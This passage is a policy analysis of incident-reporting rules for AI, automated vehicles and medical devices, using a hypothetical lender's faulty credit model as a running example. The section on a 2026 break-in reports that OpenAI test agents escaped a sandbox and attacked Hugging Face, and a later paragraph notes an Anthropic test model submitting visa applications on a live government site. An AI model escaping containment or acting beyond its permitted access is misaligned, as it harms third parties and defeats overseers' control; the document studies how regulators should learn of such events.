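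Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls an event an "AI incident" if it causes harm and an "AI hazard" if it only could. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would require companies to report both harmful incidents and near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

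The main objection to including near misses is the volume of reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting duty burdens both companies and authorities, particularly if someone has to review each report by hand. It is also unclear what counts as a near miss. If loan officers change 4% of the model's decisions, our lender makes 1,600 corrections a quarter, and each could qualify.

The regulator can avoid most of this by defining near misses by their cause. The lender could report any fault that would have changed at least 50 decisions if a person or a backup check had not caught it, and give only the total number of ordinary corrections in its periodic report. The threshold of 50 is arbitrary, and a hospital would need a much lower one because a single missed diagnosis can kill a patient.

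A rule also has to specify how to count repeated failures, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The simplest approach for deployers is to count all decisions affected by the same fault as one incident and report the number of decisions. Otherwise a lender with one bug that affects 900 people would appear to have had 900 incidents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safety filters and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security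 Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

The incident tested laws that bind developers of advanced models. California's SB 53 requires these companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

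Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all these conditions. The agents may have used every available means to solve their task without hiding anything from OpenAI, and the attack's limited damage fell far short of a catastrophe. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that gap a mistake.

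OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, under rules for general-purpose models that are separate from Article 73. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI sent the AI Office no formal report about a later incident known as RubyGems, and the law is unclear on whether it had to.

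The main weakness of the Californian threshold is that a company may have to finish its investigation before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or expose failures of safety and security. They would require only light reporting for this wide range of events and more demanding disclosures for a narrower range. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

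None of these rules applies to a company merely because it uses AI. If our lender's AI agent broke into another company's computers, the lender would not have to report it under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Article 73 would apply only if the agent was a high-risk system and the break-in led to one of the four harms. Regulators could close this gap by requiring deployers to report events that staff can confirm in the logs without first deciding whether the agent was being deceptive, such as an AI system using an account or network that it had no permission to use.

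The US government has also started to require reports. In September 2026, there was still no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). On 9 October, the White House's AI task force told companies that they must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Anthropic had just revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website.

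The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The original announcement specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The process appears to be aimed at AI developers. Matias and Zhang (2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*) argue that reporting has to reach further, because hundreds of thousands of agent tools are already in circulation, many built for finance and business operations.

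### What the form should ask

Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission's form with the CSET proposal and the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), which has 29 criteria. They then offer their own template.

| | Commission | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | Context of use, autonomy, other systems involved | Detailed technical documents, such as model cards and datasheets | Model name, version and intended use; further details optional |
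| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause; root cause in the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Detailed causal categories from the start | Suspected factors from a list that includes "unknown", plus a description |
| Harm | Main types of harm, with a focus on users | Main types, with a wide range of affected groups | Main types, plus frequency and whether a remedy is possible | Main types; numbers of users and non-users affected |
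| Timeline | Start, detection and end | Dates of the incident | Dates of the incident | Start, detection and end, each marked known, estimated or unknown |

(Sidhu and colleagues cite the Commission's separate form for general-purpose models, but the fields they describe, such as serial numbers, seem to come from the one for high-risk systems.)

The template by Sidhu and colleagues suits a first notice better than the more detailed forms, because the lender can mark an answer as estimated or unknown and correct it later. The authority gives each incident a number that links the first report to later ones. A deployer often knows little about the cause in the first days, and our lender may never see its supplier's technical documents, so a long compulsory form could lead it to guess or delay the report. The more detailed forms would be more useful to researchers comparing causes across many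 incidents.

The Commission's form focuses on users, which is a poor fit for lending because a credit model's users are the lender's staff and the people it harms are applicants. Sidhu and colleagues ask for separate numbers of users and non-users, so refused applicants would appear in the report.

Their "end date" is the day the system returned to normal, but the harm may last much longer. A lender can repair its model in an hour but take two months to contact the people it refused. The form should therefore ask both when the system was repaired and when the deployer finished putting things right for the people affected. It should also ask how many decisions the system made while the fault lasted, since 900 wrong refusals among 1,000 applications is a far higher error rate than 900 among a million.

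### A report about 900 wrong refusals

Our lender installs version 4.3 of its credit model. Thirty days later, a loan officer handling a complaint notices that the model counted an applicant's parental benefit as zero income. Since the update, the lender has decided 13,200 applications and refused 6,180 of them. That is about 206 refusals a day instead of the usual 176, an increase that would not have triggered an alert set to go off when refusals double.

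The lender sends a short notice on the day of the discovery, updates it on day 15 and files a full report on day 60.

| | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | At least 5; estimated 350 to 2,700 | 900 | 900 |
| Who they are | Unknown | 720 women and 180 men | The same |
| Cause | The model ignores parental benefit; reason unknown | The update renamed a data field | The lender also installed the update without testing it |
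| State of the system | Back on version 4.2 | Version 4.2 | Repaired version, tested on past applications |
| Remedy | None yet | Letters sent to all 900 | 520 have a loan, 120 borrowed elsewhere, 260 have not replied |
| Other lenders | Unknown | The supplier is checking | Four more affected |

On day 1, the loan officer checks a random sample of 20 other refusals and finds the same fault in four. That is 20%, but the sample is so small that the true share could be from about 6% to 44%, which is why the estimate is wide. The lender saves a copy of version 4.3 and its logs, notifies the authority and the software company, and then goes back to version 4.2. Under the Commission's draft, the lender probably doesn't have to notify anyone yet, because five cases are not a large-scale violation.

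By day 15, the lender has rerun all 13,200 applications with the correct incomes. Women made up 45% of the applicants but 80% of those wrongly refused. The fault led the system to wrongly refuse 12.1% of the women and 2.5% of the men. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in access to services, which gives the lender good reason to treat the fault as a serious incident. If the lender had waited for this result before telling anyone, the authority would have learned of the fault two weeks later than it did, and other lenders might have kept using version 4.3 until then.

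The full report takes longer mainly because the lender has to wait for people to reply. Of the 120 who borrowed elsewhere, 70 have sent details of their new loans, which cost them an average of €180 more in interest. The lender can report €12,600 in known losses and mark the total as unknown. It knows that the model would have approved the 900 if it had received the right data, but not whether they would have repaid.

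The software company finds the same fault at four smaller lenders, two of them in other EU countries. Together, these lenders had wrongly refused 180 people, and none of them had noticed the fault. If the fault now counts as a widespread infringement, the software company must report it within two days of learning this.

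## Crash reporting by operators of automated vehicles

Since June 2021, companies in the United States have had to report crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This rule, the Standing General Order, is probably the longest-running national incident-reporting rule written for AI systems in everyday use. It applies to operators as well as manufacturers, so a company that runs robotaxis built by someone else also has to report.

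NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* is meant to do all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular city, and may not need anyone at the wheel. *Level 2 driver assistance* steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay engaged throughout. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, who do not have to report crashes, so the reporting duty falls on the manufacturer.

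### What triggers a report

The deadline depends on how serious the crash is. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a request to renew the order's paperwork approval for three years, sets out the conditions:

| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | The same, except that a tow alone is not enough |
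| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something | No report |

A crash counts if the system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Without this margin, the data would omit a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control.

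The margin also brings in some crashes that the system had little to do with. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles. In 107 of them, a person had been driving for longer than an emergency manoeuvre takes. Including such crashes seems reasonable, because investigators can set aside irrelevant reports but cannot examine reports they never receive.

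The deadline for reporting a crash runs from when the company has "notice" of it, meaning it has received information from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, even if it has not verified the facts. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer's reporting period starts only when the deployer has identified a serious incident. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and argues that verifying the facts first would delay them.

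This trigger would need some adjustment for lending, because about 300 refused applicants appeal to our lender each quarter, and all of them allege a wrong decision. A rule could start the reporting deadline when someone alleges a specific fault, such as that the model ignored some income, and leave ordinary disagreements to the periodic report.

### The 2025 amendment

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and had to update the report after ten days. NHTSA replaced this with a single five-day deadline. According to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the one-day deadline meant companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly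 noteworthy crash.

A regulator should therefore base its deadline on how soon it can act on a report. Twenty-four hours may still make sense for an attack on a lender's document reader, if the authority can warn other lenders the next day. NHTSA's reasoning depends partly on companies continuing to make those direct calls, which the order does not require.

The amendment also reduced duplicate reporting. Previously, the operator, the vehicle maker and the software developer might all have had to report the same crash, and Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to their 977 incidents. Now one company's report is enough unless another has materially different information, although each company is still responsible for making sure that someone has reported. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report.

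Dropping these nil reports is less risky for crashes than it would be for loans, because NHTSA can check its files against police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints, and so has some chance of noticing a missing crash. Hardly anyone outside a lender can tell when it has wrongly refused a loan, so a regulator that received no report would not know whether the lender had found no faults or had stopped looking.

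NHTSA now expects about 110 companies to send 9,574 reports a year:

| Type of report | Reports a year |
|---|---|
| First reports on Level 2 crashes | 3,704 |
| Five-day reports on automated driving systems | 2,810 |
| Monthly reports on automated driving systems | 2,615 |
| Updates | 445 |

The agency estimates that companies will spend two hours on each report, for a total of 19,208 hours and about $2.4 million a year, down from 31,319 hours under the previous version. That averages roughly $250 per report, or $22,000 per company, though the companies with the most vehicles will pay far more.

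The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, considers these estimates too low because they leave out crashes that companies examine but decide not to report. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under older safety rules. If checking each one took half an hour, that alone would add 9,000 hours a year. Not all of those claims involve driver assistance, but the objection is sound. The time needed to comply with an incident rule includes the time spent searching for incidents, and a regulator of lenders should account for that time too.

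### The Cruise case

NHTSA uses the order to find safety defects. It says the Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations but doesn't say how many. The best-documented case began with a report from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, that left out the most important fact.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the agency a video of the whole incident the next day and then left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports. Cruise first described it in an update on 3 November.

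NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both reports. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million and to submit a plan for improving its reporting. It had also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them.

Cruise left the dragging out of its report on the first day, when it already had the video, and again on the tenth. The one-day deadline therefore does not explain the omission, though critics had told NHTSA that it made inaccurate reports more likely. A regulator with only the two written reports would have learned that a car hit a pedestrian, but not that it then drove on with her underneath. Our lender's regulator could reduce the risk of such omissions by requiring the relevant logs with any report of a serious fault.

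California revoked Cruise's licence for driverless operations, and a month after the crash the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. It is hard to say how much the federal reporting rule contributed to these outcomes, because a crash this severe would have attracted attention anyway and NHTSA had the video before it received the report.

The settlement also required Cruise to report, every 90 days, how many vehicles it had operated and how many miles they had travelled in each zip code. Cruise had to list material software updates and known traffic violations, and give the safety measures and thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its service. NHTSA imposed this periodic reporting after an incident, and its general order still requires nothing similar from other companies.

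### What critics wanted to change

NHTSA received 14 comments on its 2026 renewal request. Most supported the order but asked for changes, often in opposite directions.

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected to the redaction of three fields that companies may claim are confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative of the crash. It also pointed to a weakness in the definition of notice. Ford collected data on its BlueCruise driver assistance but had not designed its systems to transmit crash data. It learned of one fatal crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of another after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify crashes.

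Our lender could likewise delay its reporting clock by not looking for faults, which is another reason to require random rechecks of refusals.

State officials worried about minor crashes because, as their association argued in *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), patterns of small failures can be the earliest sign of a defect. The association overstated how much the amendment had removed. It assumed that a crash needs a monthly report only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage and the automated vehicle was alone or did the striking, when any one of these conditions is enough. But some patterns could still go unreported. If a software fault made robotaxis brake too sharply, and other drivers kept hitting them from behind, causing $800 of damage each time, none of those crashes would need a report unless it met one of the five-day conditions.

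The carmakers wanted NHTSA to exempt Level 2 systems from crash reporting, arguing that a human remains in control and that half of new cars now offer such features. They also asked for five business days to report instead of five calendar days. They wanted to report a crash only if the system was in use within 5 seconds before it, rather than 30, to match an international rule. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 830 metres in 30 seconds and 140 metres in five.

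NHTSA did not change the order. It replied that minor "fender benders" rarely give it anything to act on, that reports of near misses would add to the burden, and that companies that don't want to work through a weekend can file before it. The law requires the agency to protect confidential business information, but it said it would keep reviewing what it could release. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen most of these questions.

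### Why crash counts do not rank companies

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the public files alone. Companies whose cars transmit more data also learn of more crashes, and so report more. NHTSA acknowledges both problems and says it designed the order as an early-warning system and did not intend it to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates.

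IIHS (2026) asked the agency to require every company to report monthly mileage by location. For now, researchers must rely on companies that publish it voluntarily, mainly Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) combined Waymo's mileage with 648 of its reported crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 to estimate what an insurer should charge.

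| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Estimate for insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 to 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.2 to 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 8.0 to 12.7 | 6.1 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 | |

Waymo's crash rate is three and a half times as high in Austin as in Phoenix, a difference too large, given the intervals, to be explained by chance in the crash counts. Streets and traffic vary from city to city, so a national average for Waymo would be a poor guide to the risk in either place.

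But the intervals don't account for error in the mileage, which is an estimate. Jang interpolated Waymo's published totals to fit the period, then split the result by each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025. Austin's share was 6.3%. Waymo started in Phoenix in 2020 and in Austin only later, so Austin's share of recent miles was probably larger. If it was 10%, Austin's cars drove 11.6 million miles and its rate was 6.4, below San Francisco's. Phoenix's true rate was probably somewhat higher than 2.9, because its share of recent miles was probably smaller. If Waymo had to report its monthly mileage for each city, these estimates would be unnecessary.

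The last column shows how an actuary handles thin data. It combines each city's own rate with the average for all four, using a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with the amount of driving:

Estimate = weight × city's own rate + (1 − weight) × overall rate

Austin has a weight of only 0.115, so its estimate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1. Phoenix, with far more miles, has a weight of 0.455. A regulator could use the same method for small lenders, whose error rates vary widely from quarter to quarter. This would make rankings more stable, but it could also hide a small lender that really is much worse than the rest.

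### Comparisons with human drivers

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Robotaxi companies had to report tiny scrapes that human drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the crash narratives and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They judged 78% of the 736 crashes in their final sample too minor for a reasonable person to report.

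On this basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

Jang's 5.6 crashes per million miles and the human rate of 4.06 measure different things, so they do not show that Waymo's cars crash more often than people do. Jang included minor crashes that Teoh and colleagues would have excluded, and the periods and reporting thresholds also differ. The IIHS result is the better guide to how Waymo compares with human drivers, although it depends on the researchers' judgement and Waymo's own mileage figures, and does not apply to other robotaxi companies. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every narrative will become impractical as fleets grow.

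*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted the crash narratives into the categories that NHTSA uses for human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). In the more serious rear-end collisions, other vehicles hit the automated vehicle about eight times as often as it hit them. Regulators cannot determine from these results whether automated vehicles crash more or less often overall.

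The study also shows how data from the reporting form can mislead. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so an analyst who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and only one from another company. Tow-aways are misleading too. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, because operators often tow cars that are barely damaged but cannot resume driving themselves. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, which accounts for roughly 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injured someone.

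The operators' narratives were less reliable than the tick-box fields. At least 20 of the 112 narratives about crashes in which an airbag deployed did not mention the airbag. The language model's readings also tended to reflect the operator's point of view. The contact data showed that the automated vehicle did the striking in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. A lending regulator that plans to have AI read its incident reports should put key facts, such as the number of people refused credit, in separate fields.

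### California's disengagement reports

California instead required companies testing vehicles to report every *disengagement*, meaning each time the automated mode was switched off, even if a test driver did so as a routine precaution. The figures depended heavily on the instructions each company gave its drivers, so they did not reliably measure how well the software drove.

Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which they do 200 times, and four of those takeovers prevent a crash. Company B tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely. They take over 20 times, and ten of those takeovers prevent a crash. Judged by its number of disengagements, B looks ten times better than A, although its cars came close to crashing more than twice as often. Company A could immediately reduce its disengagements by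 telling its drivers to wait longer, but this would make its tests more dangerous.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) eventually abandoned the measure. The DMV complained of "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, and concluded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026).

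In California, companies must now report a takeover only when the test driver was responding to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists hard braking, vehicles that get stuck, a wider range of collisions and miles travelled among the things companies must report. The federal order does not require them to report miles travelled. The duties depend on the type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

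The new definition still depends partly on the company's judgement. If a car hesitates at a junction and the test driver takes over, the company decides whether the software failed or the driver was being careful. Hard braking is easier to verify because the vehicle records its own speed, and a fixed threshold would apply the same test to every company. The DMV can use mileage to turn these events into rates, though it would still need to separate driving in quiet suburbs from driving in busy city centres.

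The 2026 rules also give the state more ways to respond. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to answer. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather without shutting it down. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from state freeways after the company's cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The federal order would not require a report when a car enters a construction zone without hitting anything, because that is not a crash.

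Federal policy may limit what states can collect. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants a single national data system and a ban on separate state reporting, and NHTSA says it aims to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state rules. A single national form would save companies work and make the data easier to combine. But if NHTSA's permanent regulation replaced California's reports and still did not require mileage, regulators would lose the figures they need to calculate a crash rate.

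## Adverse event reporting by hospitals and device makers

A hospital that uses a medical device is much like a deployer of AI, and the device's maker is much like the provider. Since the 1990s, US law has divided the duty to report accidents between the two, under Part 803 of the federal rules on medical devices. Part 803 also covers devices that contain AI.

### Who reports to whom

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives these deadlines:

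| Who | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | The maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Annual summary of these reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Maker | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
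| Maker | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 working days |

The hospital's duties also apply to nursing homes, surgical centres and outpatient clinics, but not to doctors' offices.

The threshold for reporting is low. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a hospital's ten days to report start when its medical staff have information that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event. The device only has to be a possible factor, and user error counts as a cause, so a hospital must report even if it blames the surgeon. This seems better suited to AI than the European Commission's exclusion of unexpected user errors, because it may take weeks to find out whether the software gave bad advice or the doctor misread good advice.

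An EU deployer must inform the authorities as well as the provider, but an American hospital usually reports a serious injury only to the maker. The hospital has ten working days to report and the maker then has 30 days to tell the FDA, so the agency may learn of an injury more than six weeks after hospital staff did. The FDA should get a better report in return, because the maker must investigate every event and obtain any information the hospital left out, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules.

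The drawback is that the FDA's account of an injury comes from the company whose product may have caused it. The FDA can partly check that account by comparing the maker's reports with the hospital's annual summary. But a hospital that reported nothing all year does not have to send a summary, according to FindLaw's *If I am a user facility, what must I include*. The FDA therefore cannot tell a hospital without accidents from one that ignores the rule, the same problem that arose when NHTSA dropped nil reports.

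### How much goes unreported

In 2016, the FDA said that some of the 17 hospitals it had inspected had failed to file required reports of deaths or serious injuries. It had chosen hospitals linked to known device problems, so the findings can't be used to estimate the national compliance rate.

The evidence on the side-effects of medicines is much better. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions. In the median study, 94% of these reactions never reached the local, regional or national reporting system, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%.

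Doctors and nurses did not reliably report even the more serious adverse reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for the more serious reactions was 95%.

These underreporting figures are too uncertain to estimate the number of events from the number of reports. If a regulator receives six reports and 94% of events go unreported, there were about 100 events. If 82% go unreported, there were about 33, and if 98% do, there were 300.

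Hospitals may report device deaths more reliably than doctors report drug reactions, because hospitals must report device deaths, while reporting a drug reaction is often voluntary for doctors. But AI errors could be harder to notice than a drug reaction such as a rash, because a patient whose tumour the software missed has nothing to show a doctor. Training may reduce under-reporting. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

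### AI devices in the FDA's database

The FDA has long published adverse event reports on medical devices in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, using a dataset of 823 AI devices. Most AI devices have no reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found MAUDE reports for only 52 of 903 devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar share, 5.2%, and describes this as lower than the rate for devices without AI. The rate may be lower because AI devices are safer, or because their errors are harder to recognise.

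Two types of product account for 63% of the 943 reports: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood-glucose meter (275). In Babic and colleagues' breakdown by product type, the top four types account for 82%, which contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports. They warn against concluding that these products are unsafe, because the makers may just report more diligently. A product with few reports can be more worrying. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two, but both were about failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

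Many reports lack basic facts, and those on AI devices are less complete than those on devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Babic and colleagues' counts for the second row give 65% rather than 73%, which is still well above the figure for all devices. The missing locations matter most for AI, because the same software can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Makers sometimes asked the user for the missing information and got no answer. Regulators should treat an incomplete report as a reason to ask questions. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled nine of the 18 devices with a report or safety notice coded "insufficient information", compared with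 4.8% of all the devices, though these numbers are small.

The event categories can also mislead. Two of the 943 MAUDE events were classified as deaths. Both involved users of the glucose meter, but neither report attributed the death to the meter. In another case, a heart test missed a patient's disease, and the maker reported an injury although it had traced the error to an analyst. Babic and colleagues consider this a misclassification. The company was probably right to report it, because the rule counts user error as a cause, but the form should have had a separate field for the AI's role.

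Researchers also struggle to find the relevant reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the naming system for devices has no codes for AI, so the study team had to screen reports by hand. The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of those reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

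The investigation's main example is TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 in about four years afterwards. That is around nine times as many a year, but the rate per operation would be unchanged if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often. The reports do not establish whether AI caused any of the injuries, and the current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that it did.

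In March 2026, the FDA launched a database called AEMS and planned to replace MAUDE with it by the end of May. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the launch does not change what companies must report, so the public may see the same incomplete reports sooner.

### Failures that are not malfunctions

MAUDE's three main event categories are malfunction, injury and death, and many AI failures fit none of them. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That prediction may have been sound. If the software gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, it is badly calibrated, but nobody can see this from one patient's report.

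The legal definition of a malfunction has a similar problem. It covers a device that fails to meet its specifications, including the claims on its label, or otherwise fails to work as intended. Suppose a label says software detects 90% of fractures. At a hospital with 20 fractures, it should miss about two. If its detection rate there has fallen to 80%, it will miss about four, but software that still met its claim would miss four or more about 13% of the time. The hospital could not identify any single event as a malfunction.

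Performance may decline gradually as patients change, so this drift has no obvious event date. Poor performance in one group can also go unreported. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin-cancer tool that responds to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, so it gives paler patients more false alarms. Each false alarm might lead only to an unnecessary check, not to a death or serious injury.

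A wrong output that a clinician catches is even less likely to reach the FDA. If a radiologist spots a bleed that the software missed, the hospital does not have to report the miss, because hospitals have no duty to report malfunctions. The maker must report the miss only if the maker learns of it and a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which only 4% described near misses. Doctors may also stop using a tool they find unhelpful without telling the maker.

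Hospitals need their own figures on how often staff catch such errors. According to Health Data Management, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker argues that a hospital can't learn how well clinicians check X-rays just by requiring them to look. ECRI has extended its problem-reporting network to AI and has begun receiving reports.

Part 803 accounts for patterns to some extent, since a trend analysis can alert a maker to an event that needs a five-day report, according to the eCFR. But the rule does not tell makers to look for drift or compare patient groups. Babic and colleagues propose that makers report every three months on significant changes to training data or conditions of use, and on performance in different groups. As in lending, the deployers hold much of this information, so hospitals would have to share it with makers.

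Adverse event reports seem to miss many recalled devices. Makers recalled 43 of the AI devices in Ren and colleagues' study, and 29 of those had no matching report in MAUDE. Some reports may have used a different product name, but a regulator that relied only on MAUDE could have overlooked most of these devices.

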